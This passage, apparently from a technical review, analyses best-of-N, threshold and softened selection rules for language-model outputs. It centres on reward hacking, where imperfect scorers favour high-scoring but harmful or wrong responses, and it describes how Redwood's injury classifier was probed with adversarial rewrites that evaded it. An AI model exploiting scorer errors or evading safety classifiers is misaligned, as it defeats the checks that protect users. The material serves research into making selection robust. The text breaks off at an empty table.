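Their main result concerns the win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base distribution, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error, ε, by how often the score and the true quality disagree about which of two random base responses is better. The upper bound on best-of-N's loss from this error grows roughly in proportion to N·ε. For the batch rule, the matching term is M·ε, and the only term that depends on N is 1/N, so drawing more candidates never weakens the guarantee.

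In the invented story-completion example, best-of-1,000 returns a harmless completion less than half the time. With the same 1,000 draws and M = 5, the batch rule chooses at random from the top 200, about 99% of which are harmless.

Sriraman and Block describe this as eliminating reward hacking, their term for selecting responses that score well but are poor. They prove the narrower claim that extra draws do not increase reward hacking. The rule can still select high-scoring errors if M is too large. With M = 1,000 and a very large batch, about 80% of the selected story completions would be injurious. Users still have to tune M, just as they have to tune N for best-of-N. For this reason, Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when users do not need the freedom to add draws safely.

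The win rate also understates tail risk, because it counts a dangerous response and a slightly dull one as equal losses. The older guarantee is more relevant to rare and severe harms. Under it, the batch rule never makes a response more than M times as likely, however many candidates it draws.

### Returning nothing

Some prompts have few or no good candidates. If 90% of the completions for a prompt are harmful, five draws will all be harmful 59% of the time. Best-of-5 then returns a harmful completion even if its classifier is perfect. A threshold rule with a cap on the number of draws can return none of them, and the system can then refuse the request or pass it to a person.

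The injury filter of Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was an early attempt to reach very low failure rates with a threshold. They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further on fan fiction and used it as the generator. They then looked for the strictest cutoff that did not noticeably reduce story quality. They measured quality by asking people to choose between filtered and unfiltered completions, where a 50% preference rate meant no change. They found that the filter could reject a third of proposed completions with a negligible effect on quality. At this cutoff, the share of injurious completions fell from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

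The second figure rests on only two failures, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. It also depends on how often the generator wrote high-scoring errors. Such errors existed, since people could easily write injurious sentences that the first classifier rated as safe. But the generator rarely produced them, and a filter that passes two-thirds of a prompt's completions cannot make any completion more than 1.5 times as likely. A much stricter rule could have raised the probability of these errors by more.

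The researchers also tried to remove the errors through adversarial training, in which people search for failures and the classifier trains on them. Contractors wrote examples by hand, a language model paraphrased them, and a later tool suggested word changes that would lower the estimated danger of a sentence describing an injury. After the training, contractors using the tool produced new failures at half the earlier rate. On ordinary prompts the failure rate was 0.002%, not measurably better than the earlier 0.003%.

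The Redwood team became more critical of the project later in 2022. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, they wrote that they had fallen well short of their original aim of building a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious completion. Random sampling still turned up failures. The project's main success was therefore the moderate cutoff, which had worked before any adversarial training.

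The experiment did not include best-of-N, so it is better evidence for moderate selection than for preferring thresholds to best-of-N. Best-of-N can also abstain if the winner must meet a minimum score. It then returns nothing only when all N candidates fall below that score, as does rejection sampling with the same cutoff and a cap of N draws. The rules still differ when several candidates pass, since best-of-N returns the highest scorer and rejection sampling returns the first one it finds.

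### False positives on hard prompts

Critics of rejection sampling object that retrying until an answer passes produces many false positives on hard prompts, because precision falls when correct answers are rare. The table shows the size of this problem for a classifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. In the table, best-of-10 uses only pass or fail as its score and breaks ties at random.

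| Base accuracy | Precision of accepted answers | Average draws without a cap | No answer, cap of 10 | Wrong answer, cap of 10 | Wrong answer, best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 2.2 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 10 | 35% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 47.6% | 53 | 83% | 9.1% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 8.3% | 92 | 90% | 9.5% | 99% |

Without a cap on retries, rejection sampling always returns an accepted answer eventually, so it is wrong 92% of the time on the hardest question. The objection is therefore correct about uncapped retrying. But it is not a reason to prefer ordinary best-of-N, which is wrong even more often on that question because it returns an answer even when every answer fails.

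A cap of ten draws reduces wrong answers on the hardest question to 9.5% of runs by abstaining more often. Accepted answers are no more reliable, with precision still at 8.3%. The capped threshold loses almost no correct answers compared with best-of-10. At a base accuracy of 0.1, both rules return a correct answer in about 59% of runs, but the capped threshold gives no answer in most of the runs where best-of-10 gives a wrong one.

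The cap also preserves the guarantee against rare harms when the cutoff is a fixed score. On hard questions, a smaller fraction of candidates passes a fixed cutoff, so the 1/alpha limit is weaker, reaching 92 in the last row. But with ten draws, no candidate can become more than ten times as likely to be returned, because the rule can only return candidates it has drawn.

A cap on attempts has to be low enough to stop the search before false positives dominate. Across many questions, accepted answers become less reliable as attempts continue, because the easy questions finish early and the hard ones remain. This does not happen on a single question, where every attempt has the same chance of producing a false positive. If half of the questions have a base accuracy of 0.5 and half have 0.001, 97% of answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 23% of those accepted on the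 tenth.

This makes the best number of attempts finite if the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and abstaining scores zero. Another attempt helps only if an answer accepted on that attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. For the mixture above, this holds up to the seventh attempt, so the best cap is seven. If a wrong answer loses four points, the best cap is five. If it loses less than about 0.09 points, more attempts always help, because even very late answers are right about 8.3% of the time. These caps ignore the resources each draw uses, and counting them would lower the best cap.

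Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion about code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They studied language models that repeatedly attempt a programming problem until a solution passes a set of unit tests, which are automatic checks of what a program does. The tests in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks cover only part of the required behaviour, so some incorrect programs pass. When returning an incorrect program does enough harm, the best number of attempts is finite, and under realistic assumptions it can be below ten.

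They also found that models with lower accuracy on a single attempt produced more false positives. A weak model that retries until it passes the tests may therefore never match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. Capping the number of attempts can reduce the number of wrong programs the weak model returns, but only by leaving more problems unsolved.

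## The view that best-of-N is sound

Defenders of best-of-N accept that it sometimes returns a high-scoring error, but they consider this risk small for the values of N that people use. They argue partly on practical grounds and partly from theorems. Most of these theorems define success in terms of the score or pairwise comparisons, so they apply less directly to rare and severe errors.

### A fixed budget and no cutoff

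Best-of-N has a fixed budget, its draws can run in parallel, and it has no cutoff to estimate. It also needs no extra training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that it can be added to almost any model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if human preferences change, the operator only has to update the reward model, whereas methods that train the generator have to train it again.

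Best-of-N is also immune to some scoring errors, because only the order of the scores matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but best-of-N still picks the candidate it would pick with a perfect scorer.

Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of these differences, so the training data do not determine how high the scores for a prompt are overall. A fixed score cutoff might therefore pass nearly every candidate for one prompt and none for another. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it only compares candidates for the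 same prompt.

A cutoff at a top fraction has the same advantage of relying on ranks, and choosing at random from the top fraction of a batch also keeps the budget fixed. Relying on ranks is therefore a reason to prefer best-of-N to a fixed score cutoff, but not to every kind of threshold.

### The KL formula and its correction

The theoretical case starts from KL divergence, because researchers treat a small divergence as a sign that the output keeps the generator's other abilities. If scores are continuous, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a candidate at quantile u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners:

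KL = ln N + (N−1) · E[ln u].

The chance that the winner's quantile falls below e^(−t) is e^(−Nt). This means that −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N, so E[ln u] is −1/N and

KL = ln N − (N−1)/N.

A cutoff at the top 1/N has a divergence of ln N, which is nearly one nat more when N is large.

The derivation treats every draw as a different output, but a language model can produce the same text twice. An output with base probability p occupies an interval of quantiles of width p. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-N returns the output with probability b^N − a^N. Dividing this by b − a gives the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the output's probability, which is the average of N·u^(N−1) over the interval. The continuous formula treats each point in the interval as a separate output and counts the differences between their factors as divergence. Because x·ln x is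 convex, averaging the factors first cannot increase the total, so the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For best-of-64 and a δ of one in a million, this is 0.008 nats. The error is much larger on prompts with only a few likely answers. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far too high at about 20 draws. The correction favours best-of-N, because published comparisons that rely on the formula overstate how far best-of-N moves from the base distribution.

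### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

The win rate under the score is the chance that the selected candidate outscores a fresh draw from the base distribution. For best-of-N it is N/(N+1), because the fresh draw is equally likely to have any rank among the N+1 candidates and outscores the selected candidate only if it ranks first.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated the highest win rate that any rule can reach at the same KL divergence. A candidate at quantile u beats a fresh draw with probability u, so the win rate equals the average quantile. The best rule multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c means stronger selection. Its win rate is

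1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c.

The table compares this optimum with best-of-N and with a threshold, all at the same KL divergence.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate | Threshold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 92.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% | 97.9% |

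Best-of-N is always less than one percentage point below the optimum, and the gap is largest at N = 2. The two rules are close because N·u^(N−1) equals N·e^((N−1)·ln u), and ln u nearly equals u − 1 when u is near 1. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also compares the densities of best-of-N and exponential weighting.

The threshold does worse in the table because the table compares the two rules at equal KL divergence. It does better when the average number of draws is equal. With an average of four draws, its win rate is 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-N is better for a given KL divergence, but that rejection sampling is better for a given amount of computing.

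The optimal rule is also the ideal solution of RLHF when each score is replaced by its quantile. Best-of-N can therefore be close to an RLHF optimum without the weakness that RLHF on raw scores has in the adversarial sentence example. A score of 100,000 dominates the exponential weighting when raw scores are used, but a quantile can't exceed 1.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters to imitate best-of-N. Two standard methods of training on preference pairs reached similar win rates only with much larger side effects, such as nearly doubling average response length. But the reward model that ranked the training samples was also used as the true measure of quality, so the experiment contained no high-scoring errors.

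Best-of-N also does well when success means a high average score instead of a high win rate. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the largest possible gain in average score for a given KL divergence, without assuming continuous scores. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to their estimate of this limit, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short. They derived the limit assuming that the score being maximised is the right one. For imperfect scores, they showed theoretically that the gap between the ideal and actual gains grows as the scoring error increases and as the KL penalty weakens.

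*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) describes best-of-N as "safer" than the base distribution because its lowest-scoring outputs have a higher average score than the base distribution's. This comparison is a poor measure of safety against high-scoring errors, which are at the top of the scale.

A small KL divergence from the base distribution gives little protection against rare errors. A distribution 3.17 nats from the base can return a candidate 27% of the time even if the base returns it once in a million samples. Best-of-64 has the same divergence, but it makes any candidate at most 64 times as likely as the base does, so it would return this one at most 64 times in a million.

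### Win rate judged by true quality

Sriraman and Block give a stronger defence, because they allow the scorer to be wrong and count wins by true quality. They compare best-of-N with a comparator, meaning any better distribution of responses one would like to match. As before, ε measures how often the score and the true quality rank two random base responses differently.

Their bound also depends on how far the comparator is from the base distribution. For any number M, the excess mass is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the base probability. Suppose the comparator chooses at random from the truly best 2% of responses, which makes each of them 50 times as likely as under the base distribution. Its excess mass is 50% for M = 25 and zero for M = 50.

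Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of the comparator's by at most

(M + N)·ε + (excess mass at M) + e^(−N/M),

for any choice of M. The first term comes from the scorer's errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the score and the true quality disagree about the winner and a fresh draw at most N·ε of the time. A similar argument for the comparator gives M·ε. The other two terms cover the chance that a batch of N draws is too small to imitate the comparator. When the batch is large enough, best-of-N does at least as well under the score as any other way of choosing from the same batch, including one that imitates the comparator.

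Sriraman and Block also proved that no selection procedure can do much better in the worst case. For any procedure, some scorer with error at most ε and some comparator make the shortfall at least about the smallest value of M·ε plus the excess mass. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Even with a perfect scorer, matching some comparators that make responses M times as likely takes about M draws. They conclude that best-of-N is close to optimal in both accuracy and computation when win rate is the goal.

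The result depends heavily on ε being small compared with 1/N. For the comparator that uses the best 2%, take M = 50 and N = 250. If the scorer misranks one pair in 10,000, the bound is about 0.04, ignoring the constant. If it misranks one pair in 100, the bound is about 3, which is useless because a win rate cannot fall by more than 1. A scorer that ranks 99% of pairs correctly would usually count as excellent, and best-of-250 might still work well with it, but the theorem cannot guarantee this.

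The bound is also weak when quality has only two levels and the score has many. In the story example, 82% of random pairs are equally good, because both completions are harmless or both are injurious. Whenever the score ranks such a pair, ε counts half a disagreement, so a score without ties has an ε of at least 0.41, however well it separates harmless from injurious completions. The result suits cases where quality is graded, such as how helpful a reply is, or where both quality and score are pass-or-fail.

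Many public evaluations count wins against a strong outside model instead of against the base generator. The theorem extends to this case if no response is more than L times as likely under the outside model as under the generator, but the error term grows by a factor of L.

### Scores with heavy tails

Another worry about best-of-N is that the winning score might grow out of control when scores are heavy-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that it grows slowly for a broad class of such scores. They call a score sub-Weibull with parameter θ if the chance that its size exceeds t is at most

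2·e^(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K. A θ of 2 describes tails like those of a Gaussian, a θ of 1 describes exponential tails, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails.

If a single draw exceeds t with probability e^(−t^θ), the highest of N draws is typically near the level that one draw exceeds with probability 1/N. Setting e^(−t^θ) equal to 1/N gives t = (ln N)^(1/θ), the rate at which the highest draw typically grows with N.

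| N | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 4,096 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 69 |

For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, the corresponding limit on the average highest score is √(2 ln N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this limit to analyze best-of-N and a more pessimistic selection rule.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this slow growth with optimisation under a limit on KL divergence. For any heavy-tailed score and any KL limit above zero, distributions within the limit can have arbitrarily high average scores, because putting a little probability on extremely rare outputs with enormous scores barely increases KL divergence. Best-of-N cannot do this because of its cap of N.

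Some heavy-tailed distributions are not sub-Weibull. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, is not sub-Weibull for any θ, because its tail falls as a power of t. Its typical maximum doubles with every eightfold increase in N, so it eventually outgrows any power of ln N.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the score. Suppose an operator replaces every score with its quantile. No score can then exceed 1, and the average score can rise by at most one half for any N. Best-of-N still selects the same candidates, including the high-scoring errors. A limit on how far the score can rise therefore does not show whether the selected candidates are good.

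The same mathematics is more useful when applied to harm. The winner cannot be more harmful than the most harmful of the N candidates, so if harm is sub-Weibull, the average harm from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of ln N. But checking that harm is sub-Weibull requires knowing the harm that the score missed.

### High win rates and high regret

Critics object that best-of-N can have a high win rate under the score and still give poor results. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that its win rate can approach 100% while its regret grows. Regret is the average true quality of a comparator minus that of the selection rule.

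For example, suppose 1% of candidates are worthless but score above all the others, and the scorer ranks the rest perfectly. Best-of-10 returns a worthless candidate 10% of the time, best-of-100 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always does. Meanwhile, the win rate under the score rises from 91% to 99% to 99.9%.

Counting wins by true quality would expose this failure, but it can hide a rarer and more severe one. Suppose ordinary candidates have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the scorer ranks them perfectly, but one candidate in 10,000 gets the highest score despite having a quality of −1,000. Best-of-100 returns such a candidate about 1% of the time, so it still beats a fresh base draw in 98% of comparisons. Its average quality is about −9, compared with 0.4 for the base distribution. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee low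 regret in general. They defend win rate by arguing that people often judge responses only by comparing them, so the numerical size of a reward may have little meaning. This argument is reasonable for style or helpfulness, but less so for injuries or financial losses.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed regret directly. They measured the scorer's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and true quality under the base distribution. This ε is a different quantity from the pairwise error above.

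Best-of-N multiplies the probability density of responses at score quantile u by N·u^(N−1). The average scoring error among winners is at most ε, the root-mean-square error before selection, times the square root of the multiplier's mean square. That mean square is N²/(2N−1), so the bound is about ε·√(N/2). With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.57 at N = 64 and 1.13 at N = 256.

They also proved that such growth can occur. For any N and any ε up to 1/4, there is a case in which the regret of best-of-N is at least ε·√N, up to logarithmic factors. The comparator in this case stays close to the base distribution, so it is a realistic standard. The harm comes from unlikely responses that the scorer overrates, which are more likely to appear in larger batches. The theorem describes a worst case for each N, so it does not show that best-of-N gets worse with every imperfect scorer as N grows.

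### Limiting the budget

Defenders reply that nobody has to use a large N. The upper bound of Huang and colleagues has one term that falls as N grows, because more draws make good responses easier to find, and another, ε·√N, that rises with both N and the scorer's errors. The best N balances the two terms.

How well this works depends on the comparator. Suppose it makes no response more than C times as likely as the base distribution does. If quality runs from 0 to 1, best-of-N with N near C·ln(1/ε) then has regret of about

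ε·√(C·ln(1/ε)).

Apart from the logarithm, this depends on ε in the same way as the best guarantee any selection procedure can achieve. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, N is about 46 and the regret is about 0.07, ignoring constant factors. Using 4,600 draws instead would raise the error term tenfold.

If only the comparator's average multiplier is limited, a few responses can have very large multipliers, and finding them takes more draws. The best guarantee for best-of-N is then proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues designed a pessimistic selection rule that closes this gap in theory. According to Sriraman and Block, however, best-of-N with the best choice of N mostly did better than the new rule or needed fewer samples in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

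The reply is therefore a good defence of best-of-N with a well-chosen N. But a good N is hard to choose because it depends on the size of the scorer's errors and on how often the generator produces good responses, both of which vary between prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know when further draws start to do harm, especially for individual prompts. The KL divergence can't be used to find that point either, because it rises by less than 0.7 nats each time N doubles, while the chance of drawing a very rare high-scoring error nearly doubles.

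## The view that neither rule should use the raw score unaltered

People who hold this view agree that a smaller N or a looser cutoff reduces the harm from high-scoring errors, but they object that the top scores remain unreliable and that weaker selection also gives up gains from the scores that are right. They propose letting a high score raise a candidate's chance of being selected without guaranteeing it, or correcting the score before selection, using information it leaves out.

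In a hypothetical batch, five candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four scores equal the candidates' true quality, but the candidate that scores 0.9 is worthless. Best-of-5 selects the highest score, so it always returns the worthless candidate.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the candidate's score and λ is a temperature that the user sets. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-N. A very high temperature gives every candidate the same chance, which amounts to a single draw from the base distribution. The method needs no labels or second model.

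With λ = 0.2, the five candidates have weights of 2.7, 7.4, 12.2, 20.1 and 90.0. The inflated candidate has 90.0 of the total weight of 132.4, so soft best-of-5 selects it 68% of the time.

As N grows, the output approaches the exponential weighting that solves the RLHF problem. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence that remains between the two is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ)) / N.

With 100 draws, this bound is 0.014 nats at λ = 0.5 and 0.37 nats at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.1 it is 55 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything. The paper also proves that the 1/N rate is the best possible in general.

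These theorems treat the score as the goal, so they don't show that soft best-of-N avoids high-scoring errors. In the earlier example, the adversarial sentence scores 100,000. Any temperature low enough to favor the better-scoring ordinary sentences over the others also causes the adversarial one to be selected whenever it is in the batch. Softening helps only if the inflated score is not too far above the rest.

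Jain and colleagues arrived at the same rule while trying to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Their method, PrivBoN, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and returns the candidate with the highest noisy score. This is identical to soft best-of-N with the noise scale as the temperature. If scoring errors are normally distributed, a moderate amount of privacy noise does not weaken the regret guarantee, which still matches the best possible up to a constant. However, the guarantee may need more than 10,000 draws.

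They tested PrivBoN with 4,096 draws on university-level multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. With one reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12.7% relative to a single draw, while PrivBoN raised it by 1.9%. With a better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 8.4% and PrivBoN by only 3.4%.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

A softer rule's strength still has to be set. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule with one adjustable parameter and a procedure for tuning it.

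The rule, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result as N. Averaging the best-of-N density over these random batch sizes gives the winner's quantile a density of

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

Best-of-Poisson is very close to the e^(cu) weighting, which has the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. When the two have the same average quantile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. Its parameter μ can take any positive value, so it also gives finer control than Best-of-N, where N must be a whole number.

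Best-of-Poisson offers little protection against high-scoring errors, because it still returns the highest-scoring sample in each batch. Its average true quality is the average of V(N), the expected true quality of best-of-N, over the random batch sizes, so it can never exceed V(N) at the best fixed N.

HedgeTune, the tuning procedure, looks for the setting at which average true quality peaks. It requires a calibration set of candidates with both a score and a measure of true quality, perhaps from a slower and more accurate judge. The procedure converts the scores to quantiles, which gives an estimate of the quality curve Q(u). For best-of-N, it then solves

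∫ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

and rounds the solution to a whole number. The left side is the derivative of V(N), so at the solution a slightly larger N neither helps nor hurts. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that score and true quality have zero covariance among the selected candidates. Until that point, stronger selection still raises quality.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality, as a function of N or μ, either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded quality, but it needs a further condition. Suppose candidates are good only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth. Average quality then turns twice, because best-of-3 returns a good candidate 61% of the time, best-of-45 about 5%, and best-of-5,000 more than 99%. The theorem does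 hold if true quality, as a function of score, turns at most once. Without that assurance, it is safer to compute V(N) for every N the compute budget allows and take the maximum, because a solution of HedgeTune's equation might be a minimum.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They set true quality equal to the score except in the top 5%, where quality fell as the score rose. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-N at its best temperature selected responses with about 10% higher average quality than best-of-N did.

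They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores counted as true quality, and in some runs they made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When true quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the small model's scores disagreed with the larger one's throughout, the best setting was no selection.

The need for labels is most limiting when errors are rare. A calibration set of 1,000 random candidates contains, on average, one from the top thousandth of scores, which is too few to tell whether quality collapses there.

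### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses weights that rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially. A candidate with score r gets weight (r − c)/β if r is above a cutoff c, and zero otherwise. The user chooses β. For each prompt, the algorithm draws N candidates and sets c so that their weights average 1.

The method then draws further candidates one at a time. It accepts each with a probability equal to the candidate's weight divided by the largest weight any score could have, and returns the first one it accepts. If it rejects all N candidates, it draws one more and returns it without applying this test.

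For the batch of five with β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.35 and the weights are 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 2.75. If the generator keeps producing these five candidates equally often, the algorithm returns the one with the inflated score 55% of the time.

The linear weights maximise the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which increases with the mean square of the factors by which selection multiplies probabilities. Those factors also determine how much selection can amplify scoring errors, which is why this penalty suits the problem. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on base candidates and C the comparator's average multiplier. With enough draws, regret is at most, up to a constant factor,

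√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

The second term comes from too much pessimism, and the third comes from trusting inflated scores. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C·ε, which matches, up to a constant, the lower bound for any selection procedure. Best-of-N cannot always match this bound, even with the best N.

For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows, so extra draws cannot push quality below a set level. Sampling with linear weights also takes far fewer draws than exact rejection sampling with exponential weights. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the linear rule makes a candidate at most about 11 times as likely, compared with up to 22,000 times for exponential weighting.

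The guarantee assumes a limited range of scores. Suppose β is set so that the ordinary sentences in the adversarial example average 99.5. With unlimited draws, the linear rule would return the adversarial sentence about 90% of the time, because that sentence's weight still grows with its score. Clipping scores at 100 reduces this to about 1 in 7,500.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with several language models and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single draw when Mistral-7B answered the GSM8K problems, with up to 8,192 draws per question.

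| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2% | +63.7% |

The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers chose the best β they tried but did not tune N. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N did about as well. They suspect this is because every answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory also predicts near-optimal results for best-of-N.

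### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no single weighting suits every prompt. Their method moves between exponential and linear weights depending on how the highest scores are spread. It measures that spread with the Hill estimator, a statistic from the study of extreme values, and needs no labels.

The algorithm draws N candidates, scales their scores to lie between 0 and 1, and takes the top K, where K is about √N. For each of these, it divides the distance from 1 of the next score below the top K by the candidate's own distance from 1, then takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the tail estimate κ. The algorithm then sets

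α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the user chooses, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to

[1 + (α−1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

When α is near 1, this is the exponential weighting of soft best-of-N. When α is 2, the weights are linear.

For the batch of five, K is 2. The top two scores are 0.1 and 0.4 away from 1, and the third is 0.5 away, so κ is the average of ln 5 and ln 1.25, or 0.92. With κ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, α is 1.90 and the inflated candidate wins 31% of the time.

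Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many scores crowd near the maximum, which differs from the usual definition. Their upper bound on regret favours linear weights when κ is very large and exponential weights when κ is very small. They argue that selection should be bold when high scores are rare, but that abundant high scores leave more room for exploiting errors. However, comparing upper bounds doesn't establish which rule has the lower regret.

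The experiments used three language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 draws. The accuracy of best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell as N grew. InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy without the later decline. A test on general instructions, with a larger reward model as the judge, gave similar results.

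Part of this advantage may come from a difference in the linear rule. Hsu and colleagues write the weights of InferenceTimePessimism as proportional to the score, without Huang and colleagues' cutoff c. On the batch of five, proportional weights give the top candidate a 35% chance at any temperature, while the original rule can raise this to 100% with a small enough β. If the experiments used the proportional version, that alone would have made it level off early.

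### What softening can achieve

Softened rules are closely related to thresholds. In the batch of five, InferenceTimePessimism gives the same probabilities as a lottery over four cutoffs. The lottery picks at random from the top four candidates 20% of the time, from the top three 30%, and from the top two 20%, and it takes the top scorer the remaining 30%.

The same decomposition applies to any rule that gives higher scores at least as much weight as lower ones, including soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson, the distribution that InferenceTimePessimism approximates, and Best-of-Tails with a fixed α. For a given prompt, each rule's average quality is therefore an average of the threshold values T(alpha), so it cannot exceed the value at the best cutoff.

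Softening also limits the effect of the classifier's errors without correcting them. An ideally chosen cutoff would do at least as well as InferenceTimePessimism and would inherit its regret guarantee. The practical benefit of softening is that a badly chosen setting may do less damage, which matters because nobody knows the quality curve for a new prompt. To do better than the best cutoff, a method has to reorder the candidates, which requires information besides the score.

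### Caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a second model to lower the scores of candidates that look unlike the generator's typical output, because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text. This reverses the curiosity methods mentioned in the title, which reward a reinforcement learning agent for reaching situations that a model predicts poorly.

The method first trains a small network on ordinary responses sampled from the generator to predict the reward model's internal features for each response. The network predicts well for familiar text and poorly for unusual text. At selection time, the method subtracts the squared prediction error, multiplied by a penalty strength, from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. It needs access to the reward model's internals but no quality labels.

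Suppose the squared prediction errors in the batch of five are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the penalty strength is 0.5. The corrected scores are then 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45, so the method returns the fourth candidate, which is the best. But if the inflated candidate looked ordinary enough for its squared error to fall below 0.7, the method would still return it.

The table compares this result with two softened rules, with best-of-5 and with a random pick. The last column shows what would happen if the score of 0.9 were correct.

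| Method | Chance of picking the top scorer | Average quality if it is worthless | Average quality if its score is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 20% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-5 | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Soft best-of-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 55% | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Caution | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the top scorer is worthless, both softened rules do better than best-of-5 but worse than a random pick. If the chance that its score is correct is known, it is better to take the top scorer when that chance exceeds two-thirds and the fourth candidate otherwise. The softened rules never have the highest average at these settings, but they are a compromise for someone who cannot estimate that chance.

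The paper proves that, in a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of a response's features, caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(ln N). The proof requires strong conditions, so it mainly shows that the idea can work.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator and OASST as the reward model. The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, then also applied it to MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers.

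| Test set | Score alone, best N | Score alone, N = 512 | With caution, best N | With caution, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
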